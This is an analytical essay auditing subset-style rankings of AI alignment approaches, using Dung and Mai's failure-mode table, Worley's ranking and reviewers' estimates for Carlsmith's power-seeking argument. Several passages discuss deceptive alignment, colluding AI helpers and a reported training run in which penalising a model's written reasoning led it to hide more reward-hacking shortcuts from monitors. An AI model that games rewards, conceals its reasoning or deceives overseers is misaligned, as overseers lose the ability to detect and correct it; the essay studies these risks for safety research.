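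A tick or a cross doesn't represent a moderate safety tax well, because whether a tax defeats a technique depends on how large a tax developers will accept. Dung and Mai describe the taxes of Scientist AI and iterated amplification as high, so developers might accept debate's tax and refuse theirs. Debate could then work while the other two went unused, so neither would be ahead of debate under every prior. With a moderate tax, debate is therefore incomparable with every other technique in the table. A single cross in the safety-tax column would hide this, because it would make the assumption that developers will accept a moderate tax look the same as the assumption that they will accept a high one.

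### Where the paper's text and table disagree

The cells marked with ticks and crosses aren't all reliable either. Dung and Mai explain each rating in the text, but some of their explanations don't match the table. These mismatches appear in both the preprint and the conference version.

The most important apparent inconsistency is in the ratings for iterated amplification, which has ticks for early deception and collusion. Dung and Mai write that its AI helpers "may be prone" to both. They are just as cautious about weak-to-strong generalization, calling collusion "a possible failure mode", yet they give it a cross. The paper's closing discussion also lists only debate and Scientist AI, not iterated amplification, as techniques that early deception might not defeat. Two crosses therefore seem more consistent.

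With those crosses, iterated amplification has every cross that representation engineering has, plus safety tax and collusion. Representation engineering therefore comes out ahead, whereas the two were incomparable in the published table. The cross for early deception alone is enough to produce this result. With that cross, iterated amplification can also no longer be ahead of debate, regardless of debate's safety tax.

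Scientist AI has a question mark for capability gains, but the text concludes that these gains are a failure mode, because a very capable system might develop its own goals or might manipulate people even without such goals. Changing the question mark to a cross makes Scientist AI and iterated amplification incomparable.

The capability column has a different problem, since it combines two claims. In the text, human feedback fails when systems become so capable that people can't judge their work, however gradually that happens. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization fail when one generation of AI is suddenly too capable for the previous one to supervise. Dung and Mai say that AI feedback is not obviously vulnerable to high capability alone. If each claim had its own column, human feedback would have a cross that AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization lacked, so it would lose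 its lead over both. Debate could no longer lead them either, even with no safety tax, because it also depends on people being able to follow the arguments of very capable systems. Representation engineering would keep its leads, since according to the text neither the level of capability nor the speed of progress affects it much.

The table below shows how the counts change as these corrections accumulate.

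| Ratings used | Strictly ordered | Tied | Incomparable | Dependent on an unclear cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Iterated amplification gets crosses for early deception and collusion | 6 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Scientist AI also gets a cross for capability gains | 6 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| The capability column is also split in two | 4 | 1 | 15 | 1 |

In the last row's four ordered pairs, representation engineering is ahead of human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and iterated amplification. Only the pair of Scientist AI and debate still depends on an unclear cell.

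Two further discrepancies concern representation engineering. In their closing discussion, Dung and Mai write that it isn't prone to bad generalization, although they call this "a key failure mode" in their detailed analysis and enter a cross in the table. Changing the cross to a tick would not alter the ordering. They also describe its safety tax as moderate in the discussion but low in the analysis. This discrepancy could matter much more. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization all have ticks for safety tax, so representation engineering would lose its lead over all three if it had a cross there. Its tick is probably right, since the detailed analysis supports it, and Dung and Mai also give human feedback a tick while calling its safety tax "moderate".

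The rating of weak-to-strong generalization for early deception is also uncertain. The rating is a cross, but according to the text, good enough feedback might prevent deception. If it were a tick, weak-to-strong generalization would move ahead of AI feedback and become incomparable with representation engineering.

These changes also affect one of the paper's recommendations. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure modes. In the published table, however, representation engineering has two crosses, as many as iterated amplification. If the ratings follow the text, iterated amplification has four. Scientist AI has two or three, depending on how collusion is rated. Scientist AI is also the only technique with a tick for bad generalization, so the case for it doesn't depend only on the count, but the case for iterated amplification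 becomes much weaker.

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and say that their list of failure modes isn't exhaustive. They deliberately left out failure modes that affect only a narrow family of techniques, which is reasonable for studying how failures overlap but leaves a serious gap in a subset test. One example they give is that representation engineering might fail if important behaviors aren't linked to stable patterns inside the model. None of the four techniques ranked below it needs such a link. Adding a column for this failure mode would remove all four of representation engineering's leads and leave no strictly ordered pair in the last row of the counts.

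## Conditions that a subset comparison leaves unstated

Adding one column removed every lead that representation engineering had, but a missing column is only one way a subset comparison can go wrong. The conjunction rule shows that X is at least as likely to work as Y, given the two lists as written. The conclusion that X is the better approach depends on seven further conditions. If any of them fails, X may still be better, but the subset argument no longer shows it.

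One numerical example can illustrate most of the conditions. Suppose A and B each have an 80% chance of being true, C has a 90% chance, and all three are independent. X then has a 64% chance of working and Y has a 57.6% chance.

### Neither list leaves anything out

Suppose X also needs a claim, E, that nobody listed and that has a 50% chance of being true. X's chance is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32%, while Y's is still 57.6%. Y looked worse only because its list of claims was more complete. X falls behind Y whenever E is less likely than C, which has a 90% chance of being true here, so even a credence of 89% in E would change the order.

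A short list of failure modes may be incomplete if it belongs to the less studied approach, or if each approach's supporters wrote its list. The same is true if a paper discusses a failure mode in its text but omits it from its table, as Dung and Mai's paper does with representation engineering.

The best repair is for the same people to write both lists, with help from critics of each approach, and then estimate the probability for each approach that nothing else goes wrong. If that probability is 90% for Y, X stays ahead only if its own is more than 81%. However, once each approach has its own "nothing else goes wrong" condition, neither list contains the other. X's list remains a strict subset of Y's only if everything that could go wrong with X could also go wrong with Y, which is most plausible when Y consists of X plus a further step.

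### A shared assumption is equally demanding for both

Two approaches can share an assumption but need stronger or weaker versions of it. "People can judge the AI's work" might appear in the rows for both human feedback and debate. Human feedback requires people to judge whole answers, while debate may only require them to judge one disputed subclaim. Someone could reasonably think there is an 80% chance that people can do the easier task and a 60% chance that they can do the harder one. If A is this assumption and X needs people to do the harder task, X's chance of working falls to 48%, and Y moves ahead.

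If Y needs the stronger version of the condition, the comparison still holds. The stronger version implies the weaker one, so X still works wherever Y does, and its advantage over Y grows.

Column headings with words such as "enough", "reliably" or "acceptable" often hide this problem because the level they require is undefined. The fix is to split the column into two or more, each with a definite level, and to mark which levels imply which. A moderate and a high safety tax needed separate columns for the same reason.

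### Neither approach keeps more value when an assumption fails

If success is worth 100 and failure is worth nothing, X has an expected value of 64 and Y has an expected value of 57.6. But if Y still achieves 30 when some of its assumptions are false, while X achieves nothing unless A and B are both true, Y's expected value rises to about 70. Any partial value above about 15 would put Y ahead of X.

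If X also kept 30, it would lead again, by about 75 to 70. Partial value therefore doesn't undermine the comparison by itself, but X must keep at least as much as Y in every state where A or B is false.

An approach is likely to keep some of its value when a false assumption affects only some tasks or some systems, as with the stability assumption in the debate safety case. Similarly, a technique that Dung and Mai mark with a cross might still work most of the time.

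Replacing the ticks with a value for each state repairs the comparison. Three assumptions make eight states, and X succeeds fully in the two where A and B are both true, so only the other six need checking.

### Cost and the chance of adoption are the same

If developers have a 70% chance of adopting X and a 90% chance of adopting Y, the chance that X is both adopted and successful is about 45%, compared with 52% for Y. A safety tax can also reverse the order, even when adoption is certain. If success is worth 100 and the safety tax is 10 for X and 2 for Y, X is worth 54 and Y is worth 55.6.

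This condition is doubtful whenever developers already use one approach and have never used the other at scale. It is also doubtful when one approach needs several companies to cooperate and the other needs only one company's decision.

The table should have separate columns for "developers will use X" and "developers will use Y". X keeps its subset lead if anyone willing to use Y would also be willing to use X, which is plausible when X is easier in every respect. A company comparing approaches for its own models can leave these columns out because it decides which approach to use, but a funder or a government needs them because that decision belongs to someone else.

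### Failure does equal harm

Suppose that success is worth 1, and that X has an 80% chance of success and Y has a 70% chance. If X fails, nobody notices until it is too late, and the outcome is worth −10. If Y fails, people notice and stop, and the outcome is worth −1.

X: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2

Y: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

X is more likely to work than Y, but it is worse than both Y and using neither, which would be worth 0. X would match Y only if its unnoticed failures caused a loss of 2 instead of 10, or if people noticed about 89% of those failures in time.

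The extra assumption on Y's list may even be the reason its failures do little harm. If Y is X plus a test that can halt deployment, Y also requires that the test not halt a safe system by mistake. In a subset comparison, this extra requirement counts against Y, but the failures that the test catches don't count in Y's favor.

It helps to ask what people would observe if an approach were failing. If nobody can name a warning sign that would appear before the damage was done, its failures are probably the more harmful kind. Deceptive alignment is the standard example, since it makes training look successful. The outcome column should then list noticed and unnoticed failures separately, each with its own probability.

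### The choice doesn't change whether the assumptions are true

The general test is valid only if the choice of approach doesn't change the probabilities of the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass an exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

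In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum assigns values to the outcomes in the example. Passing is worth 20 to the student if he hasn't studied and 18 if he has, and failing is worth −3 if he hasn't studied and −5 if he has. Not studying is better by 2 whether he passes or fails. But passing is worth 23 more than failing whether or not he studies, so studying is the better choice if it raises his chance of passing by more than about 9 percentage points.

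The best-known example comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A country is deciding whether to have nuclear weapons, and it knows that its rival will do the same. In Titelbaum's version, the outcomes have these values:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 whether or not there is a war, so it dominates state by state. But someone who believes in deterrence might put the chance of war at 10% if both countries arm and 80% if both disarm. Arming then has an expected value of −10, and disarming −30. Disarming would be better only if it left the chance of war below 60%.

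According to *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), Jeffrey thought the dominance argument needed the extra premise that the country's choice doesn't change how likely war is. A supporter of disarmament could defend this premise by granting that nuclear weapons deter deliberate attacks but arguing that they make accidental war more likely by the same amount. That would be a factual claim about war, which the table of values can't establish.

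Alignment approaches often change the model that their assumptions describe. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehavior. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty to this written reasoning. The penalty was for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

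Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Over the course of training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the wording alone would have thought that the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty, the wording stayed about the same, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. Because the run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

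A subset comparison can favor the approach that is less likely to work when the choice of approach changes the probability of a shared condition. For example, developers could penalize a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, or they could leave the reasoning alone and have staff investigate whatever looks suspicious. Both methods need the reasoning to reveal shortcuts, but investigation also needs the staff to act in time, so the subset test ranks the penalty higher. Suppose, for illustration, that the reasoning has an 80% chance of continuing to reveal shortcuts without the penalty and a 40% chance with it. If the staff have a 75% chance of acting in time, investigation has a 60% chance of working, compared with 40% for the penalty.

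Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

A choice can also be evidence about an assumption without affecting it. Perhaps careful companies are more likely to use AI control and also more likely to have good security. An outsider who learns that a company uses control could reasonably raise their credence in its security. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by what it brings about, the company itself shouldn't count this in favour of control, because adopting control wouldn't improve its security. Under evidential decision theory, which developed from Jeffrey's work, what the choice indicates also matters. Titelbaum illustrates the difference with someone who refuses a third cocktail because people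 who order one tend to have addictive personalities, and such people tend to become smokers, even though refusing the drink wouldn't change the person's personality.

The condition is most likely to fail when developers train a model on the same signal that people use to check it. Assumptions about tasks are safer than assumptions about models. For example, whether judging work is easier than doing it depends mostly on the work.

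One repair is to include the approach in the assumption. "The reasoning reveals shortcuts" then becomes two claims, "the reasoning would reveal shortcuts if developers penalized it" and "the reasoning would reveal shortcuts if they didn't". The choice of approach can't change either claim, so the general test is valid again. But the two methods no longer share an assumption, so one method's assumptions are no longer a subset of the other's, and people need a separate credence for each claim. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may eventually help people set those credences, because it introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait of a model more common, which researchers have so far mostly argued about qualitatively.

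### The approaches are alternatives

Many alignment approaches can be used together, although ranking one above another suggests choosing between them. Representation engineering ranks above human feedback in Dung and Mai's table, but developers can train a model with human feedback and then use representation engineering to adjust its internal activity. They need to know whether that second step is worth adding.

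Subset comparisons work badly when one approach adds a safeguard to another, because a list of assumptions describes things that must all be true. Suppose feedback training has a 50% chance of making a model safe, a monitor has an independent 40% chance of preventing harm if training fails, and either is enough. Together they have a 70% chance. Someone who listed the assumptions of both and multiplied their probabilities would get 20% and conclude that adding a monitor makes things worse. The combined chance is lower than 70% if the training and the monitor tend to fail in the same circumstances.

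If a new step processes the output of an earlier one and can ruin it, the whole plan depends on the new step, so that step belongs on the list. A monitor that only watches adds no such dependence. An extra assumption shouldn't count against the plan if the original approach would still work as before even if that assumption alone were false.

Two approaches are probably not alternatives if they act at different stages, such as training and deployment, or if one starts from a model that the other produced. In either case, each row of the table should be a complete plan, such as "feedback training alone" or "feedback training with steering".

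### Auditing a published ranking

Worley's 2020 ranking of three alignment approaches is a good test of these conditions because Worley uses dominance arguments and gives the reasons openly. Worley ranks ambitious value learning first, iterated amplification second and normative embedded agency last. In ambitious value learning, an AI system learns what people want and gives it to them. In normative embedded agency, developers build in decision rules meant to keep the system's choices in line with human interests. Worley defines iterated amplification broadly enough to include debate.

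The ranking concerns only the risk of false positives, in which people expect an approach to work, try it, and end up no better off, or worse off, than if they had tried nothing. It does not cover false negatives, in which people reject an approach that would have worked.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018, revised 2019) gives the reason for concentrating on false positives. Worley expects the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to end in either great success or existential catastrophe, with little in between. A false negative delays the benefits, which is a comparatively small loss, while a false positive could bring about the catastrophe. So, all else equal, researchers should accept more false negatives to get fewer false positives.

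This argument is strong if people who reject an approach then wait for a better one. But Worley also assumes that somebody will build AGI eventually. If developers who reject a sound approach go ahead with a worse one, a false negative could also end in catastrophe. And even if there are no middling outcomes, a partly successful approach could still have value by making the good outcome more likely.

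Worley's 2019 revision uses the same reasoning to decide what AI developers should assume about morality. People's values conflict, so an AI system that serves them needs a way to resolve the conflicts. Developers could assume that moral facts exist (realism), that they don't (anti-realism), or that nobody knows (scepticism). For each assumption, Worley asks what would happen if it were false.

In one example, Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. Giving Alice cake and Bob pie would satisfy both. A system that wrongly took the Golden Rule to be a moral fact might reason that Alice should go without cake because she wants others to go without it, and that Bob should go without pie for the same reason. A sceptical system could adopt a rule such as fairness provisionally and change it as it learned more. Worley concludes that scepticism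 has the lowest risk of false positives and realism the highest.

Worley's argument resembles a subset argument because scepticism makes the fewest commitments. It doesn't establish full dominance, because Worley concedes that realism, if true, could be a much more direct route to aligned AI than scepticism. Scepticism is the better choice only for someone who cares much more about avoiding false positives than about speed.

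The same paper contains a subset argument that Worley overturns. Some alignment methods work on a system's algorithms and behavior, whether or not it has a mind. Others try to influence its understanding of the world and would fail if it had no mind. The second kind needs an extra assumption, so it has a higher risk of false positives. Worley's objection is Goodhart's curse, the tendency for a measure to diverge from the goal it represents when people optimize the measure. Developers who select for behavior that looks aligned could end up with a system that only looks aligned. Worley considers this so likely that the paper recommends designing for AI with a mind, despite the extra assumption.

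The methods that work on algorithms and behavior relied on an unlisted assumption. But developers who worked on a system's mind would also have to measure their success, and Worley doesn't explain why Goodhart's curse wouldn't affect them too. If both kinds of method need the assumption, the original ranking holds again.

The 2020 ranking makes three comparisons:

| Claim | Worley's reason | Subset argument? |
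|---|---|---|
| Value learning is safer than amplification | Both must infer what people care about, and amplification could also lead the system to pursue other things as it becomes more capable | Yes |
| Amplification is safer than normative embedded agency | Amplification moves in small steps, with regular chances to stop and check | No |
| Value learning is safer than normative embedded agency | Value learning needs rules for learning values, and normative embedded agency needs rules for every kind of decision | Partly |

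The comparison of value learning with amplification depends on both approaches having the same difficulty in inferring what people care about, which may not be true. Ambitious value learning has to work out human values well enough to act on them, while amplification keeps people involved in every round and could correct some mistakes. Worley's lists of risks also don't show the overlap clearly. The risks for value learning are that no suitable rule for learning values exists, that people's behavior reveals too little, and that the system fits its data too closely to cope with new situations. The risks for amplification are that people apply too little pressure towards alignment, lose control of the process, or come to prefer less aligned AI because of competing incentives.

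This comparison of amplification with value learning omits the chances to stop and check, which are Worley's whole reason for ranking amplification above normative embedded agency. If checks make failures easier to notice, they should also count in amplification's favour against value learning, unless value learning has equally good checks. If they do count, the subset argument fails, because amplification could avoid some false positives that value learning would not.

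The case for ranking amplification above normative embedded agency also relies on the unlisted assumption that the checks would reveal a misaligned system while people could still stop it. A system good at deceiving its developers might pass every check. Regular checks could then make matters worse by giving people more confidence in it.

The comparison of value learning with normative embedded agency is a subset argument only if the rules for every kind of decision must include rules for learning values. Worley believes they would. But developers might find decision rules that don't require a system to infer values from behavior, and normative embedded agency would then avoid two of the risks listed for value learning: too little information and overfitting. Worley also argues that normative embedded agency is like a longer program, with more places for something to go wrong, but the number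 of places depends on how finely people divide the approach into parts.

Worley included this last comparison to check that the ranking wasn't circular. It isn't, but three mutually consistent comparisons can all be wrong.

Worley acknowledges that the ranking holds only "all else equal", that it compares broad approaches rather than detailed proposals, and that a critic could say it attacks weak versions of them. It also leaves out at least one approach, building AI that works like a human brain. Normative embedded agency is partly a category made up for the exercise, and Worley expects the research behind it to support the other two approaches more than compete with them, so its place at the bottom is no reason to stop that research. Worley personally believes that value learning is safer than amplification, but wrote the post mainly to demonstrate the method and encourage others to apply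 it to specific proposals. For a specific pair of proposals, the answer would probably depend on how well the checks between rounds of amplification detect misalignment, which researchers can test.

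## Deciding which priors count as reasonable

Most pairs of real approaches fail the subset test or one of its conditions, so ranking them requires limiting which priors count. If the limits are too tight, they exclude priors held by some of the people the ranking is supposed to convince. Adding a prior to the set can eliminate rankings but can't create new ones, and any ranking that survives is harder to dispute.

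### What happens as the set widens

Simplify the running example so that X works exactly when A is true and Y works exactly when B is true, with everything else equal. X's lead is then the credence in A minus the credence in B. (The percentages are illustrations.)

| Priors allowed | X's lead, in percentage points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All priors | −100 to 100 | Incomparable |
| All priors that make A at least as likely as B | 0 to 100 | X is at least as good |
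| A from 50% to 80%, B from 20% to 40% | 10 to 60 | X is ahead |
| A from 50% to 80%, B from 20% to 60% | −10 to 60 | Incomparable |

In the last row, someone who gives A 50% and B 60% puts Y ahead. The wider interval would not change the result if people also agreed that A is at least as likely as B, because that would exclude every prior that favours Y.

### Ways to build the set

Allowing all priors requires no agreement about probabilities and leaves critics no particular choice of prior to object to. But one approach then beats another only if it dominates the other state by state, which is true of few real pairs of approaches.

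An agreed order of likelihood requires people to agree on which of two claims is more likely, but not by how much. This is often much easier than agreeing on numbers, and if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as likely as the first. An order can also settle some comparisons between approaches that rely on several claims. If B is at least as likely as C, an approach that needs only B is at least as likely to work as any approach that needs C along with other things. But an order can't show whether two fairly likely claims are more likely to both be true than a third claim is. It also isn't enough when success is worth different amounts. If Y's success is worth twice as much as X's, X leads only if A is more than twice as likely as B.

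Intervals require a lowest and a highest reasonable credence for each claim. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests asking analysts how certain they are that a risk will occur and, separately, how certain they are that it won't. Someone who answers 30% to the first question and 50% to the second has in effect given an interval from 30% to 50%, because the upper end is 100% minus the second answer. Intervals are easy to state, and a critic can challenge one end without disputing the other. But the ends are somewhat arbitrary, since there is little difference between a credence of 60% and one of 61%. Setting intervals for each claim separately also allows combinations of credences that nobody holds.

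A set can instead consist of the priors of named experts and every weighted average of those priors. Each expert has to supply a whole prior, or at least enough of one to compare the approaches. A real person can then defend each extreme prior in the set, and the set preserves the connections between each expert's beliefs. Including the averages doesn't make the test harder to pass, because an approach that is ahead under each expert's prior is also ahead under any average of them. The weakness is that the chosen experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

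The last method, which statisticians call contamination, starts with a best guess and mixes in a small share of any other prior. Suppose the best guess is 65% for A and 30% for B, so that X leads by 35 points. With a 10% share of the worst possible prior for X, the lead falls to 21.5 points, and it disappears once the share reaches about 26%. This method needs only one extra number and protects against errors nobody has thought of. However, people who disagree about the best guess have little reason to accept the result, and the contaminating share has no obvious correct size.

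No method is best for every comparison. An agreed order is the most persuasive when it is enough to settle the comparison, because it requires so few assumptions. When experts disagree, using their actual priors is usually better than using intervals, for reasons that are clear in real data.

### How far experts differ

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind disagreements about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

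The answers clustered into two worldviews. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. On the statement about turning systems off, safety researchers averaged 1.3, academics 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. Still, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

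These worldviews are tendencies, and many people fall between them. Field's map of linked beliefs includes correlations as low as 0.25. The sample had at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship. Also, a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a credence. The survey is therefore better evidence about which beliefs go together than about where an interval should end.

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* described 22 participants in two camps. The concerned camp gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical camp gave 0.12%. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The study found that the concerned camp's most important uncertainties mostly related to alignment research, while the sceptics' related to lethal technologies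 and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that settled one camp's questions would often not change the other camp's view.

A more recent panel shows how much these estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two people could therefore seem to disagree about risk when they disagree about how fast AI will progress, so anyone collecting priors should ask for a separate estimate under each condition.

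Median forecasts can't define the set of reasonable priors, because they hide the spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the same panel's first report, attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Each expert's prior should include that expert's own uncertainty, and the set should cover the disagreement between experts.

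AI models are a poor substitute for a panel of experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question about extinction or similar disempowerment. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, whereas AI researchers had given answers from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement may reflect similar training data, so it doesn't show that estimates outside their range are unreasonable.

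### A comparison with reviewers' actual estimates

The most useful estimates for comparing approaches come from reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith, a philosopher, divided the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation.
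2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage.
5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares. Two reviewers, David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, both arrived at 2% but for opposite reasons. Wallace gave the first premise 10% and the fourth 95%, while the engineer gave the first 90% and the fourth 10%. Anyone who built a set of priors from overall risk estimates would treat these two views as the same.

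The estimates can be used to compare two hypothetical plans. Prevention tries to align systems before deployment, and it works exactly when the third premise is false. Recovery relies on a disaster to show people what to fix. It works exactly when the third and fourth premises are true and the fifth is false, so that the disaster happens and humanity keeps control. Success counts equally for both plans.

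Both plans take the first two premises as given. The reviewers' estimates for the first are also the most dated, since all but one of the reviews were public by October 2022 and AI has advanced enormously since then. Ten reviewers gave all three of the other estimates needed:

| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Prevention works | Recovery works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 60% | 21% |
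| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 85% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 25% | 3% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 35% | 26% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 25% | 14% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 30% | 16% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 99.9% | 0.03% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 70% | 7% |
| Anonymous engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 20% | 1% |

For Levinstein, prevention has a 35% chance (100% − 65%) and recovery has a 26% chance (65% × 80% × 50%). Prevention is ahead by at least 9 points for all ten reviewers, even though their estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of millions. It is therefore also ahead for every weighted average of their priors.

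The ranking disappears if each premise gets its own interval, from the lowest estimate to the highest, because this allows priors that combine estimates from different views of the world. One such prior takes the engineer's 80% for the third premise, Wallace's 95% for the fourth and Thorstad's 0.5% for the fifth. Under this prior, prevention has a 20% chance of working and recovery has a 76% chance, but none of the ten reviewers believes anything like this.

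The two reviewers missing from the table make the result less secure. Soares gave 95% to a claim similar to the third premise, and 95% to catastrophe if it is true. Prevention then gets about 5% and recovery at most 4.75%, a gap too small to rely on. An anonymous computer scientist gave more than 80% for the fourth premise and far less than 1% for the fifth, but no figure for the third. If this reviewer put the third premise above about 56%, recovery would be ahead for them, and the two plans would be incomparable across all twelve reviewers.

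Under contamination, the result depends heavily on which prior is the best guess. Prevention stays ahead with a contaminating share of up to about 44% if the best guess is Garfinkel's prior, but only up to about 8% if it is Levinstein's.

### When to leave out an estimate

Some estimates have to be excluded, or the set of priors may be too broad to rank any approach above another. If one respondent is certain that a claim is true and another is certain that it is false, the range between them includes every possible credence in that claim. But it is a mistake to choose which estimates to exclude by how extreme they look. Removing Thorstad's estimates, which are the most extreme in the table, leaves the ranking unchanged, while Levinstein's moderate estimates come closest to reversing it.

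A common rule is to drop the highest and lowest estimate for each claim. For the ten reviewers, this leaves ranges of 15% to 75% for the third premise, 30% to 90% for the fourth and 20% to 90% for the fifth. Recovery can still have a 54% chance of working when prevention has 25%, so prevention still doesn't beat recovery under every remaining prior. Trimming also removes small groups regardless of their reasons. Safety researchers made up 9% of Field's respondents, so cutting the most extreme tenth at one end could remove nearly all of them on a question where they agreed with one another.

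Excluding people who don't know the subject seems more sensible. Field found that only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. People who knew it better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried may be more likely to read about AI safety. Short readings didn't clearly change people's opinions. The safety researchers knew less about some standard machine-learning concepts. A knowledge test covering only safety concepts would mostly exclude sceptics.

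Forecasting records can help, but one result rarely justifies excluding anyone's prior. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous mathematics problem, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. Such a solution counts in favour of the first group's forecasts, which gave it 2.7 times the probability, but it doesn't show that a forecast of 30% was unreasonable.

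Safer rules concern how a person arrived at a prior, and they are the same whichever approach the prior favours:

- Exclude a prior that breaks the rules of probability, for instance by making A and B together more likely than A alone, unless its holder corrects it.
- Exclude complete certainty about a factual claim that evidence could overturn. A very small credence can stay.
- Ask for a new estimate when important evidence has appeared since the old one.
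- Require a reason that a critic can examine, even if the critic isn't persuaded.

Thorstad's prior passes the last test because he explains in his review why he wants a stronger argument for instrumental convergence and why he doubts that disempowerment would be permanent.

Letting people revise their priors is better than excluding them straight away. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. Repeated rounds can correct misunderstandings, but they can also pull people towards the majority. A set of priors should therefore keep a first-round estimate unless the person who gave it abandons it for a stated reason.

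### When assumptions can count as independent

The original X needs both A and B. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, X has a 64% chance of working, which is worse than Z if Z has a 70% chance. Without assuming independence, the chance that A and B are both true could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, so X and Z are incomparable. If people agree only that A being true doesn't make B less likely, the range narrows to 64% to 80%, but X and Z are still incomparable.

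Assumptions about AI often depend on the same underlying facts. If advanced systems turn out to be simple tools, both "people can turn the system off" and "the system won't deceive its supervisors" become more likely. Suppose one expert gives each claim 90% and another gives each claim 30%, and both treat the claims as independent. Someone who gives the two experts equal weight has a 60% credence in each claim and a 45% credence in both together, which is the average of 81% and 9%. Multiplying 60% by 60% would give 36%. Uncertainty about which expert is right makes the claims correlated for this person, even though each expert treats them as independent.

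Field's correlations don't measure this relationship directly. They show that people who accept one claim tend to accept another, which could happen because the claims share a cause or because people learn both from the same colleagues.

Carlsmith avoided assuming independence by making each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so that multiplying the estimates is valid. Estimating each premise still requires people to imagine that all the earlier ones are true, which is hard. Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to about 44%, although his overall estimate was 65%. He may have had difficulty with the conditions, or his overall estimate may include routes to catastrophe that the premises omit. When 21 superforecasters reviewed the report, their median estimates for the six premises multiplied to about 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Multiplying medians needn't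 give the median of individual answers, which is another reason to collect complete priors from each person.

People can first run the comparison without assuming that the claims are independent. If the ranking holds, they don't need to settle whether the claims are independent. Otherwise, anyone who assumes independence should explain why no common cause links the claims, or ask experts how likely the claims are to be true together.

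### Preventing people from choosing the set to suit the answer

Someone who wants X to beat Y in the widening example only has to keep the upper limit for B below 50%. A limit of 45% might look like an ordinary judgement, and nobody reading the final ranking would know that a limit of 55% would have reversed it for some priors.

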